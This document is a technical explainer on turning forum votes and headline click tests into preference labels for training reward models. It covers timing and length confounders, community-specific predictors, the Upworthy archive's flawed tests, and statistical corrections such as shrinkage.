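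The full model predicted story upvotes with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. This fell to 0.737 after the researchers residualised on 70 features, which means subtracting a prediction made from them. The features that best predicted votes on their own included very short, fragmented paragraphs, the number of blank lines and the amount of dialogue punctuation. When the researchers shuffled the features between stories before making the prediction, subtracting it lowered the AUROC by only 0.008, so most of the drop to 0.737 came from the features themselves.

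Timing was a bigger problem. The time of posting and a story's place in the order of replies together predicted its votes with an AUROC of 0.829, better than the full model did by reading the story. When the researchers also controlled for timing, the full model's lead over the criteria model shrank from 0.097 to 0.037. Much of the full model's apparent ability to predict readers' tastes may therefore have come from clues about when the story was posted. Alternatively, keen authors may both post early and write well. These labels use only the final score, without LitBench's rule that the later story must win, so the results show how much timing can contribute when a developer does not filter for it.

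### The risk of removing real quality

Like balancing by length, residualising can remove things that readers like. For example, correcting for dialogue punctuation may remove some of readers' liking for dialogue. Spangher and colleagues therefore treat the full model's reduced scores as lower bounds. In ten of the thirteen tasks where they applied the correction, it lowered the full model's score to the criteria model's level or below. They consider those results uninformative because they can't tell whether the correction removed confounders or readers' taste.

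The opposite error is also possible, because the audit cannot remove a confounder that nobody has listed. Spangher and colleagues found more confounders by reading the texts on which the two models disagreed most. For example, the full model was better at predicting which press releases news outlets would cover partly because of differences in which company had issued them.

A developer can reduce both risks by separating what could affect how much readers like a story from what couldn't. Posting a story at a busy hour doesn't make readers enjoy it more, and a moderator's notice isn't part of any story, so controlling for these is safe. Readers may have real opinions about length, layout and dialogue, so before controlling for such a feature, the developer should ask people who can't see the votes whether it affects which texts they prefer.

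### What written criteria miss

If a list of written criteria could predict votes as well as the full model, a developer could give the list to an AI judge and would hardly need the votes. Spangher and colleagues found that the criteria came closer to matching the full model on experts' choices than on votes. The full model's median lead over the criteria model was 0.022 in AUROC across tasks where experts had picked the best texts from a pool, and 0.047 across tasks that used votes or other public reactions. The lead was larger for public reactions in all six fields that allowed the comparison.

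Story upvotes were among the hardest labels to capture with criteria. The criteria model scored 0.665, or 0.165 above guessing, while the full model scored 0.292 above guessing, so the criteria recovered about 57% of what the full model could predict. They recovered about 85% for votes on jokes, so popular taste isn't always hard to put into words.

The 57% uses the full model's score from before residualising, and the criteria would look better against the lower score of 0.737. A small gap between the two models can mean that neither predicts much. On an annual list of the best very short stories, the criteria model did slightly better than the full model, but it scored an AUROC of only 0.605, against 0.593 for the full model. Expert picks were the hardest kind of choice for any model to predict.

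The researchers suggest that communities develop shared tastes that their members can't fully state, but say they have not proved this. Another of their experiments points to a more ordinary explanation for part of the gap. They had a language model describe each story in about 60 words without seeing its votes, then trained another model on the descriptions alone. This second model recovered 77% of the lead that a model trained on the full stories had over the criteria. So a short description of a particular story could capture most of what the criteria missed, even though nobody had found a general rule for it.

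In another test, the researchers had each model pick its top story for each of 523 prompts that had both high-scoring and low-scoring stories.

| Chosen by | Share of picks that were high-scoring stories |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.2% |
| Criteria model | 66.7% |
| Full model | 72.8% |

The full model did better in 13 of the 16 tasks that allowed such a test, though in several of those the difference was small enough to be chance. Doing better means agreeing more often with the recorded choice, which for stories is the vote. If the full model had learned clues about timing, they would have helped it here too. The result shows that the full model is better at finding what the community rewarded, which is not necessarily what readers would choose if they saw the stories side by side.

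The researchers then had both models rank mixed sets of human and AI-written texts. On average, the criteria model ranked the full model's favourite above 71% of the texts, and the full model ranked the criteria model's favourite above 69%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that choosing by written criteria loses some unstated preference. But the difference is only two percentage points, it was reversed for mathematics answers, and no human judged the texts.

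### A small validation study

A developer can run a version of the game on the labels they plan to use. One workable size is 240 pairs with 15 raters per pair. If every rater judges 20 pairs, the study needs 180 people and produces 3,600 judgements.

**Sample.** The 240 pairs should each come from a different thread, so that one unusual thread can't affect the result much. The developer groups candidate pairs by the ratio of the higher score to the lower and takes 60 from each of four bands: less than 1.33, 1.33 to 2, 2 to 5, and more than 5. The first two boundaries match the LitBench and Stanford thresholds. In half of the pairs in each band, the earlier text should have the higher score. The time rule would discard these pairs, so including them tests whether the rule is necessary.

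Raters should see both texts in full, in random order, without scores, names, badges or posting times. The developer should also delete notes that reveal the votes, such as "edit: thanks for all the upvotes". Raters choose the text they prefer, or "no preference", and mark any thread they remember.

Raters should come from the target audience, which for a recipe assistant means home cooks. A smaller group of forum members should judge the same pairs. If the forum members agree with the votes and the home cooks don't, the two audiences have different tastes, and better filters won't help. If neither group agrees with the votes, exposure or herding is a more likely cause.

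For each band of score gaps, the developer reports how often the majority chose the higher-scoring text and what share of individual choices went to that text. With 60 pairs, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the study can distinguish 55% from 85% but not 65% from 72%. Adding pairs reduces this margin more reliably than adding raters. Fifteen raters will get some close pairs wrong. If 60% of the audience prefers one text, a majority of 15 will choose it about 79% of the time. The developer should also split each pair's raters into two groups and check how often their majorities agree. If the two groups often disagree, the votes can't be expected to match either group closely.

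Replacing the 68% in the formula above with the accuracy in each band gives the highest score a model can reach on that band's labels without reproducing their errors. The raters' judgements can also settle doubtful cases from the audit. Suppose the longer text has the higher score in 65% of pairs. If raters choose the longer text about half the time, the developer can balance the data by length and lose little. If they also choose it 65% of the time, balancing would remove a real preference.

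## Training a model to predict a community's votes

A developer who has filtered and checked a forum's votes can train a model to predict how the forum's members would vote on a new text. The model can then rank new comments or score a chatbot's replies without further votes.

### Fitting a predictor to one community

In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of predictor on 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit forums about gaming, science, politics, personal advice and general questions. From each forum they took 2,500 comments in the top 5% by score and 2,500 from below the 70th percentile. They trained the predictors on 80% of the comments and tested them on the rest. Leaving out the quarter of comments between the two groups made the task easier than ranking all of a forum's comments.

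The best predictor was an encoder, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers instead of writing a reply. The researchers combined these numbers with measurements of the comment's mood, readability, politeness, toxicity and word choice. A small final layer turned all of this into a probability that the comment came from the top group. They trained the whole system to make the correct answers more probable, using three passes through the training comments.

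| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Low toxicity alone | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, given only the comment | 0.58 |
| An older model trained on votes from across Reddit | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, also given the forum's description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Small language models trained on the votes, given only the comment | 0.64–0.65 |
| The same small models, with the same extra context | 0.70–0.71 |
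| One encoder for all 15 forums | 0.73 |
| A separate encoder for each forum (average) | 0.74 |

The separate encoders' average AUROC was 0.76 for political forums and 0.72 for gaming and science. The average rose to 0.79 when the top group was the top 1% and fell to 0.70 when it was the top 10%.

The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, and Goyal and colleagues did not match them by time of posting. Posting time affects votes, which makes them harder to predict when the text doesn't reveal it, so the encoder may predict the community's taste better than its AUROC suggests. But it may also have learned to use clues in the text about when a comment was posted, as the model that predicted votes on r/WritingPrompts stories may have done.

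The extra context may have helped for a similar reason. Most of its benefit to the small models came from the comment being answered, which can explain a joke or show that a reply is relevant. But that comment can also reveal that the reply sits below a popular comment, where more people will see it.

### Why prompted models did worse

The researchers also prompted GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini to do the task, without training them on votes. With no special instructions, these models missed over 80% of the top comments. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes to find out why. It often rejected short jokes as low effort, marked comments down for swearing, and dismissed in-jokes on gaming forums as irrelevant. It also accepted some comments that sounded authoritative but fell short of the standards of an expert forum such as r/AskHistorians.

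The prompt's wording may explain some of the misses. It asked whether a comment was in the forum's top 5%, but half of the test comments were. A model that treated 5% as the base rate would answer yes only if a comment had features at least 19 times as common among top comments as among the rest.

Answering only yes or no also lowers AUROC, because all comments with the same answer tie. The AUROC is then the average of the share of top comments accepted and the share of low-scoring comments rejected. Suppose a model could reach 0.70 by rating comments on a graded scale, and its ratings for both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If it answers yes or no instead and accepts only 4% of the low-scoring comments, it will accept about 16% of the top ones, and its AUROC will be 0.56.

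Other prompts, which asked the models to reason step by step or consider the community's values, cut the miss rate by nearly 30 percentage points. But GPT-4o's AUROC stayed between 0.56 and 0.60, so these prompts mostly just increased its share of yes answers. The true gap between prompted models and encoders is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table. Asking the prompted models for a score out of 100 would give a fairer comparison.

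Choosing between two comments avoids the problem because the model doesn't need a cutoff. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 45 Reddit communities. GPT-4o picked the higher-scoring comment 57.9% of the time, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary reward model trained on votes. Training on votes therefore seems to help, but Li and colleagues describe no matching by time, so the trained model may have learned clues about exposure that GPT-4o had no chance to learn. The gap was only five points on the LitBench stories, which Fein and colleagues had filtered for timing and length.

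GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are also well behind current models, so 0.62 is not a limit on what prompting can achieve. *CommunityBench* (2026) used more recent material, from 6,919 communities up to September 2025. According to Goyal and colleagues, it found that language models systematically struggle with preferences specific to a community. But the models it tested, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, are also no longer new.

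Giving a prompted model a few examples can help, depending on the task. In *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026), models predicting a post's exact like score made much smaller errors with a few examples than with none, though a specialised model still did better. In *VASTU*, three examples raised GPT-4o's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.60. Examples may mainly teach a model what scores are typical, which helps it guess a number but not rank comments.

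### Telling the model which community it serves

The simplest way to adapt a predictor to a community is to train a separate one for it. In *VASTU*, this raised the best encoder's AUROC by only 0.01, although the shared encoder had 15 times as much training data. Logistic regression, a much simpler model that adds up weighted features, gained more, rising from 0.65 to 0.69. A capable model may recognise the forum from the comment and adjust its prediction.

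Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, found a larger benefit from separate models, using decision trees trained on features of Reddit posts. Separate models for 100 forums had an average AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.654 for a shared model. Forums whose language differed most from the rest of Reddit tended to benefit most. The shared model did better on some forums for memes and pictures, where the text gives little information and a separate model has fewer posts to learn from.

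A developer can instead train one model and put the community's name in the prompt. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) calls this community preference optimization. The researchers built 1.37 million training pairs from 187 Reddit forums on science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. In each pair, the preferred comment had to be posted later than the other and have at least twice its score, as the Stanford researchers recommend.

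Reward models trained with the forum's name were more accurate than those trained without it, by between 0.1 points (for science) and 1.2 points (for gender and sexuality). Even with the name, accuracy was only 64% to 66%.

The researchers then trained a text generator, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, in two stages. They put the forum's name before each question and trained the model to imitate the preferred answers. Next they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the reward with

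r(text) = β log [p(text) / p₀(text)]

Here p is the probability the generator now gives the text, p₀ is the probability it gave before DPO, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the probability of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected one.

GPT-4 judged which answers would get more upvotes on the forum in question. It chose answers from the model trained with forum names over answers from one trained without them 55% of the time for gender and sexuality, 60% for politics and 62% for history. When the researchers gave the model the name of a random forum from the same subject area, its answers won only 41% to 48% of comparisons against those it wrote with the correct name, which shows that it had learned to use the name.

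These win rates rely on a prompted model to predict upvotes, the task on which GPT-4o did poorly in *VASTU*. Kumar and colleagues also asked people who resembled each forum's members to predict which answer would win upvotes. For r/AskWomen, for example, they asked women who used Reddit. The raters chose the model trained with names in 46.5% of judgements and the other model in 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The clearest difference was on r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while the results for history were mixed. About 42% of the raters were new to the forum they judged and prepared by browsing it for five to ten minutes. Because the raters predicted upvotes instead of stating their own preferences, the test doesn't show which answers members would like.

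The forum's name helped less when the question already made the forum easy to identify. *KARMA* (2026) instead withholds forum names, authors and times from one of its two reward models, in the hope that the model will learn what makes a reply work in any conversation. It labels a comment successful if its score is at least 40% of the score of the comment it answers. This partly corrects for exposure, because both comments appear in the same thread.

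Li and colleagues wanted a model that also shows what each community values. They chose 19 attributes, nine of them matters of style, such as humour, formality and politeness, and ten of them broad values, such as security and tradition. Their method has four steps:

1. A large language model rewrites real comments at five levels of an attribute, for example from unsupportive to very supportive, while trying to keep everything else the same.
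2. For each attribute, a small model learns from pairs of these rewrites which version has more of it.
3. A preference model reads a post and a comment, and gives each attribute a weight that depends on the context. It adds the weighted information from the small models to its own reading of the comment and produces a score.
4. As training continues, the researchers hide the attribute information more and more often, so that the finished model can work without it.

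The model picked the higher-scoring comment 84.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues describe this difference of 27 percentage points as a 46.6% improvement, which is relative to GPT-4o's accuracy. The attributes contributed little, as the same model was right 83.7% of the time without them. Adding information about time to an ordinary reward model made more difference, raising its accuracy from 80.9% to 83.7%.

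| Method | Shared model | Adapted to the community |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders, *VASTU* | 0.73 AUROC | 0.74 AUROC |
| Separate decision trees, *The Language of Approval* | 0.654 AUROC | 0.726 AUROC |
| Forum's name given to a reward model, *COMPO* | 63.3–66.1% accuracy | 64.2–66.2% accuracy |
| Latent attributes, *PrefPalette* | 83.7% accuracy | 84.9% accuracy |

The studies used different forums and labels, so the improvement within each row is more informative than the differences between rows. For example, accuracy in the last row is almost 20 points higher than in the row above, probably in part because Kumar and colleagues required the later comment to win and Li and colleagues did not.

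Li and colleagues trained their model on comments from 2022, and its accuracy fell to 69.3% on comments from January 2023. Communities are unlikely to change their tastes so quickly, so the model had probably learned something particular to the 2022 data, such as which topics were popular that year. Developers should therefore test such a model on comments written after its training data ends.

### Learning from what a community accepts

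Some communities have few votes, or discuss matters so sensitive that asking members to rate replies could harm them. For these cases, Gerard and Volkova's *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) proposes learning from the replies a community has accepted, without preference labels. The method assumes that a good reply resembles what people there usually write in similar situations.

To score a reply, the method converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which amounts to a point in space. It finds the 150 earlier conversations most similar to the current one and measures how closely the replies in them surround the new reply:

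density(x) = average of e^(−d²/2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the new reply to one of the earlier replies, and σ sets how quickly influence fades with distance. Suppose σ is 1 and there are three earlier replies. Reply A, at distances 0, 1 and 1 from them, has a density of 0.74, while reply B, at distances 2, 2 and 3, has a density of 0.09. The method therefore labels A as preferred, and a developer can use the pair in DPO.

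Gerard and Volkova checked these labels against the votes in the Stanford dataset. On seven forums, the denser reply was also the higher-scoring one 57% to 72% of the time. The SteamSHP reward model, which was trained on the votes, picked the higher-scoring reply 65% to 80% of the time. The density method came within two percentage points of SteamSHP on r/AskHistorians but was 15 points behind on r/AskCulinary. It did worse with randomly selected replies than with replies from similar conversations.

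This test shows that typical replies tend to get more votes. It does not show that density measures approval, because the researchers calculated density from all the replies in the training data, including those that had lost their comparisons. The Stanford dataset also excluded comments with a score below 2, so the test didn't include replies that had merely escaped removal.

On a real forum, a reply may survive because members liked it, because nobody saw it, or because no moderator was available. Gerard and Volkova say that acceptance reflects the people with the most power to shape a forum, and should not be read as endorsement or consent. The method was more accurate when the votes strongly favoured one reply, which suggests that density and approval are related. But an unusually good answer may get a low density because it resembles few earlier ones. To find out how much mere survival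 contributes, a developer could calculate density once from all surviving replies and once from only the highly upvoted ones, and compare both with members' judgements.

The researchers also trained models for eating disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and for Russian-language groups that document conflict. AI judges rated the replies on relevance and on how authentic they sounded. On three of the four sources, the judges preferred the density-trained model in 55% to 58% of comparisons with a model that had only imitated community text. For Reddit, the paper gives both 53.8% and 58.8%. On a smaller sample, the AI judges agreed with the majority of human experts about 78% of the time.

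This method would reproduce a community's harmful norms along with its helpful ones. In an eating disorder group, for example, a reply can sound authentic and still do harm. The method can also fail when none of the candidate replies is close to anything the community has written. In one example, someone was discussing the safety of a weight-loss drug from compounding pharmacies, and the method ranked a reply about the keto diet higher. Gerard and Volkova advise against using the method across a whole platform and recommend human supervision for communities that are small, divided or changing quickly.

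### The language that wins approval

*The Language of Approval* also estimates which features of a post affect its votes, using 11 million posts from 100 Reddit forums between May and September 2020. The researchers compared posts in the top quarter of their forum's scores for the month with posts from the bottom half on the same forum and day. They adjusted for the hour of posting and grouped posts whose authors had similar records, since a successful author's next post is likely to do well anyway.

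Each result is the change in a post's odds of reaching the top quarter when a feature increases by one standard deviation. For example, 43% higher odds would raise a post's chance from 25% to about 32%.

| Feature of the post | Change in the odds of a high score |
|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion instead of asking for specific help | +43% |
| Easier to read | +40% |
| More adverbs, such as "very" | +5% |
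| More positive emotion | +4% |
| More tentative words, such as "maybe" | −3% |
| More toxic | −5% |
| More conjunctions | −8% |
| More of its sentences are questions | −29% |

New users had 6% lower odds of a high score than established ones, but gained more from clear writing. Politeness, supportiveness and agreement together predicted high scores with an AUROC of only 0.573, so friendliness explains little of how people vote on these forums.

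The researchers call these effects causal, assuming that no unmeasured factor affects both the language and the votes. That assumption is more plausible for readability than for the largest effect. Rewording a request for help with a broken printer won't turn it into an invitation to discuss the worst printers ever made. The person asking for help may also care more about getting an answer than about a high score.

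An average across 100 forums can hide opposite effects. In *VASTU*, polite and supportive language was the strongest sign of a valued comment on advice forums, but counted slightly against comments on gaming, science and political forums. Comments in which people wrote about themselves were valued more on advice forums but less on science forums. A chatbot trained on the average would be warmer than some communities prefer and less warm than others do.

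A forum's written rules cover little of this. The 100-forum study examined the rules of five forums where its models predicted votes especially well, with AUROCs between 0.848 and 0.921. The rules dealt mainly with what people may post, how to format it and how to stay civil. They encouraged clear titles and discouraged hostility, which matches the voting, but barely covered explaining causes, making comparisons or avoiding tentative language.

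This audit shows what the rules leave out, but it didn't test how well they predict votes. The nearest test is in *VASTU*, where adding a forum's name and description to the prompt raised models' AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. Descriptions are shorter than full rules, so the rules might help more. But moderators use rules mainly to decide what to remove, and votes rank the posts that remain. A developer who gives a model only the rules can expect it to avoid many removals, but the model will still need examples of what members upvote. Written criteria alone similarly missed part of what made stories popular.

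## Reading a click test

A click test avoids most of the problems with forum scores. Random assignment makes the audiences for the two headlines alike on average, including in when they visit, and visitors can't see how many others have clicked, so there is no herding. If two headlines for the same article appear in the same place and their click-through rates differ by more than chance would explain, the headlines caused the difference.

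A click test works only if both versions run at the same time. If a site shows one headline on Monday and the other on Tuesday, any difference in clicks may come from the day rather than the headline. Even with random assignment, a click isn't a considered judgement of the article, and the result describes the people who visited that page at that time. Tests can also go wrong when the software doesn't assign visitors at random or too few people see each version.

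### The Upworthy archive

Much of what researchers know about headline tests comes from Upworthy, an American media site founded in 2012 and known for headlines many people called clickbait. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the results of every test the site ran between 24 January 2013 and 30 April 2015. The 32,487 tests compared 150,817 versions and drew about 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks. *LOLA* (2024) reports that tests had 4.64 versions on average, each with an average of 3,569 views and 54 clicks, a click-through rate of 1.52%.

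Upworthy's editors combined headlines and images into "packages". When a visitor requested a page, the software picked one of the packages at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked on it. The site ran only one test at a time. Packages sometimes appeared at the bottom of the page, where many visitors never scrolled. This placement lowers every package's click-through rate, which makes differences harder to detect but doesn't favour any package.

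Packages in the same test often had different images, so a developer who wants to compare headlines should pair only packages with the same image. The two headlines must also come from the same test. Upworthy's staff believed the audience could change a lot between tests, because a widely shared article about a celebrity could fill the site with that celebrity's fans for a day. A headline with a 2% click rate in one test is therefore not necessarily better than one with a 1% click rate in another.

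The editors tested only the packages they thought would do best, and had no plain headline as a control. A label from the archive shows which of two attention-seeking headlines drew more clicks, but not whether either would have beaten a simple description of the article.

### Unequal groups

In 2023 a scholar told Matias that in some tests, the versions had received suspiciously unequal numbers of views. Statisticians call this a sample-ratio mismatch, and checking for it takes one line of arithmetic. If a site divides 10,000 visitors between two versions at random, each version's count will typically be within about 50 of 5,000. A split of 5,200 to 4,800 is four standard deviations from equal, and chance produces one at least that uneven only about once in 16,000 tests.

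Unequal groups are a concern because whatever made them unequal may also have changed who is in them. The difference in size alone isn't a problem, since the click-through rate is clicks divided by views. But if one version loads slowly and impatient phone users leave before the site counts them, the people who remain are a different audience. More visitors won't fix this, because the same kind of person will keep leaving.

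In a 2024 notice, *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias and colleagues reported that the problem may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total, all between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. They suspect the cause was the site's cache, which stored copies of pages to cope with surges of visitors. The cache apparently stored a page with one version, served it to everyone until the copy expired, and then stored a page with another. The versions would then have run one after the other, which brings back the problem of timing. Matias (2024) adds in a blog post that the imbalance varied with the hour at which editors published a test, as the cache explanation would predict, but that Upworthy's former engineers could not confirm this explanation.

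Matias and colleagues advise researchers to leave these tests out of causal research, and the Upworthy Research Archive's documentation describes a column that marks them. Seven teams that had already published causal research based on the archive repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests, and none of their findings changed materially.

That result is less reassuring for someone who makes preference labels. A few thousand faulty tests will hardly move an average over more than 20,000, but each would still produce a label, and that label may be wrong. Equal groups don't prove that a test was sound either, because a cache that switched between versions every few minutes could have given each about the same number of views.

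### How much of a difference is chance

Even a sound test is noisy, because clicks are rare. If two versions have n views each and both have a true click-through rate of p, the standard error of the difference between their measured rates, which is the typical size of the error from chance, is

standard error = √[2p(1 − p)/n]

If two equally good headlines each get 5,000 views and have a true click rate of 1.5%, the standard error of the difference between their measured rates is about 0.24 percentage points. The measured rates will differ by more than about 0.48 points, nearly a third of the click rate itself, in 5% of tests. Researchers usually call a difference significant (p < 0.05) if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A result of 120 clicks against 150, with 10,000 views each, falls just short, at p = 0.07.

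Suppose headline A has a true click rate of 1.5% and headline B has 1.65%, a worthwhile 10% improvement. With 5,000 views each, B will get the higher measured rate in about 73% of tests. If the developer keeps only significant results, about 9% of tests will pass, and B will win about 94% of those. This rule makes the labels much more accurate but discards most of the data. It also exaggerates the improvement, because a lead must be at least 0.48 percentage points to pass, over three times the true difference.

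The site would need about 108,000 views per version to detect this improvement 80% of the time, 30 times as many as the average Upworthy version received. Upworthy never calculated in advance how many views a test would need. Its editors watched the results and stopped when they were satisfied, which raises the risk of a false winner. If an editor checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant difference, a test of two equally good headlines will produce a winner about 19% of the time, instead of 5%.

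The editors' dashboard also displayed a figure called "significance", which Matias and colleagues warn is not statistical significance. It compared a package with packages from earlier tests on the same pages, and its formula kept changing. A developer should calculate statistical significance from the views and clicks instead.

*Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) found that, among 61 experiments that could stop at different times, those with the largest estimated effects had a slight tendency to stop earlier. People may have stopped when they saw a lead that was due to chance, but a large real effect also justifies stopping early.

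### The best of several versions

Testing many versions can also make the winner look better than it is. Suppose a site tests several headlines with 5,000 views each, and all of them have a true click rate of 1.5%. One will come out on top by luck, and its measured rate will tend to be higher the more headlines the site tests.

| Headlines tested | Average measured rate of the leader | True rate of the leader |
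|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60% | 1.50% |
| 5 | 1.70% | 1.50% |
| 10 | 1.76% | 1.50% |
| 20 | 1.82% | 1.50% |

Searching a click test for its clearest pair risks the winner's curse. Five equally good headlines form ten pairs, and the chance that at least one pair differs significantly at the 0.05 level is about 29%. A developer who chooses pairs this way should therefore require stronger evidence when a test has more versions. A simple way is to multiply each p-value by the number of pairs in the test before comparing it with 0.05.

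In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish two ways of measuring the winner's curse. One compares the leader's measured click rate with its own true rate, and the other compares it with the best headline's true rate. Suppose the leader has a measured rate of 1.9% and a true rate of 1.6%, while the best headline has a true rate of 1.7%. The first measure gives 0.3 percentage points and the second gives 0.2. The 0.1-point difference is the click rate the site loses by choosing the wrong headline.

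The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each measured rate towards the average of all the versions:

adjusted rate = average + w × (measured rate − average)

w = variance of the true rates / (variance of the true rates + sampling variance)

The sampling variance is the square of a single version's standard error, about 0.03 squared percentage points with 5,000 views. The developer can estimate the variance of the true rates by subtracting this from the variance of the measured rates. If measured rates within a test have a variance of 0.07, the true rates have a variance of about 0.04, so w is 0.04/0.07, or 0.57. In a test that averages 1.5%, a leader with a measured rate of 2.0% then has an adjusted rate of about 1.79%.

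Shrinkage keeps the versions in the same order when they all have the same number of views, but it can change the winner when views are unequal. Suppose one headline got 12 clicks from 500 views, or 2.4%, and another got 200 clicks from 10,000 views, or 2.0%. Using the same average and variance of true rates, the first shrinks to 1.61% and the second to 1.86%, so the second is the better choice despite its lower measured rate.

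A handful of versions is too few to estimate the variance of the true rates well, so developers usually pool many tests. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) warns that pooling assumes all the experiments resemble one another, which is often untrue. Headlines about politics might vary more in appeal than headlines about pets, and a shared formula would then shrink the political ones too much. To reduce this problem, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments. It adds that repeating experiments on a large scale would also overcome the winner's curse but costs too much. A news site with visitors to spare could still rerun its two best headlines.

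Another option is to choose the winner with half of the views and measure its rate with the other half. This removes the bias, but each half is noisier than the whole. Berman and colleagues compared such methods in simulations and found that none was always best. The unadjusted rate did well when the versions differed greatly, and cross-fitting, which swaps the two halves and averages the results, did well when they were nearly equal. Taking the leader worked best for choosing a version, as opposed to estimating its rate.

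Coey and Hung (2022), in *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization*, give a related reason for optimism. Using data from 4,677 internet experiments, they showed that picking the best treatments is easier than estimating how good they are, because most mistakes are between nearly equal treatments and lose little value. But a preference label records only which option did better, so a mistake between near-equals counts as much as any other. Coey and Hung note that selection is harder when all mistakes count equally.

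A developer can bring the cost of mistakes back into the labels by recording how certain each one is. Suppose two headlines have 5,000 views each and one leads by 0.3 points. That isn't significant, but if the true rates vary as in the shrinkage example, the leader is really better with a probability of about 83%. The loss for training a reward model can use this probability directly:

loss = −0.83 log σ(r(leader) − r(other)) − 0.17 log σ(r(other) − r(leader))

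The model then learns a modest preference for the leader instead of treating it as a certain winner. As with close votes, uncertain labels are more acceptable in training data than in a test set.

### Which headlines win clicks

In *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (2023), Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues used 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines to look for wording that wins clicks. The headlines in each pair had the same article and image. The next table converts their main results into the chance that a headline with a given feature beats one without it, when the two are equal on the other features they measured.

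| Feature | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| "I", "me" or "my" | 56% |
| "He", "she", "it" or related words | 55% |
| Words for negative emotions, such as "awful" | 54% |
| "A" or "an" | 53% |
| "They" or related words | 52% |
| Longer than the other headline | 52% |
| "We", "us" or "our" | 46% |

Each effect is small, and all the features together predicted the winner only 54.4% of the time. Accuracy rose with the difference in click-through rate, but never above 58.3%. Chance explains part of this low accuracy, because many pairs were so close that the recorded winner may not have been the better headline.

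Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, studied 12,448 of the tests and found that each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average rate was 1.39%, so a negative word would raise it to only about 1.42%, a difference too small for any single test of Upworthy's usual size to detect. Gligorić and colleagues also estimated that positive words lowered the rate, but the effect was not significant.

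Upworthy randomized which headline each visitor saw, but not the wording of the headlines. A headline with a negative word usually differs from its rival in other ways too. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) makes this explicit in its analysis of 417 tests that compared a question headline with one that wasn't a question. The result is the effect of the question headline as a whole, not of the question mark. The label for a pair of headlines can therefore be sound even though it remains uncertain why one of them won.

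Jung and An (2026) show how to turn the archive into labels in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*. They left out the period of faulty assignment and compared only headlines with the same image and opening paragraph. From each test they took the pair with the strongest evidence of a difference, provided it was significant at p < 0.05. Tests from before October 2014 gave 4,928 pairs for training, and later tests gave 2,892 pairs for evaluation. About two-thirds of the later tests had a qualifying pair.

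An open model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the click results, picked the winning headline in 86.5% of the test pairs. Without that training, the same model was right 53.7% of the time when asked which headline it would click on as a reader. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1% of the time when asked which headline had the higher click-through rate. Headlines phrased as questions tended to lose, but the untrained model favoured them, and Opus 5.5 underestimated how much they put readers off.

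The 86.5% also implies that at least about 86% of these labels name the headline that really drew more clicks. In a sound click test, wrong labels come from chance, which a model can't learn from the text the way it can learn the confounders in votes. The figure is this high partly because Jung and An chose clear pairs, and it would be lower for a dataset that included close ones.

### When each version reaches different people

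Upworthy's own software chose which version each visitor saw. A developer who runs a test through an advertising platform has less control. The platform first assigns each user at random to one of the two versions. Its algorithm then selects which users in each group see their assigned version, favoring those likely to respond to it. Researchers call the result divergent delivery.

A click test can make the worse version look better if the platform shows the two versions to different mixes of people. For example, if B has a higher click rate than A among both young and old people, A can still have the higher rate overall if the platform shows it mostly to old people, who click more on everything.

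| Version | Rate among the young | Rate among the old | Who saw it | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% | 20% young, 80% old | 5.2% |
| B | 3% | 7% | 80% young, 20% old | 3.8% |

A's overall rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.2%, and B's is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 7% = 3.8%. If half of each version's audience had been young, A's rate would have been 4% and B's 5%. More views would only make the wrong conclusion, that A is better, look more certain. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

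Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, observed divergent delivery in recruitment advertisements they tested on Facebook for the City of Detroit. They gave the platform the same target audience for all 14 advertisements, which reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw advertisements for officers in a domestic violence unit, but 47.4% of those who saw advertisements for patrol officers.

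A gap of five percentage points is much too small to cause a reversal like the one in the table. Even if women clicked at 2% and men at 1%, the gap would change the overall rate by only about 0.05 points. Braun and Schwartz's invented example of a reversal needs a much larger gap, with one type of user making up 42% of one audience and 74% of the other. But they argue that the algorithm relies mostly on information it doesn't report to advertisers, so hidden differences between the audiences could be larger than the gender gap. For the same reason, adjusting the results for age and gender may not be enough.

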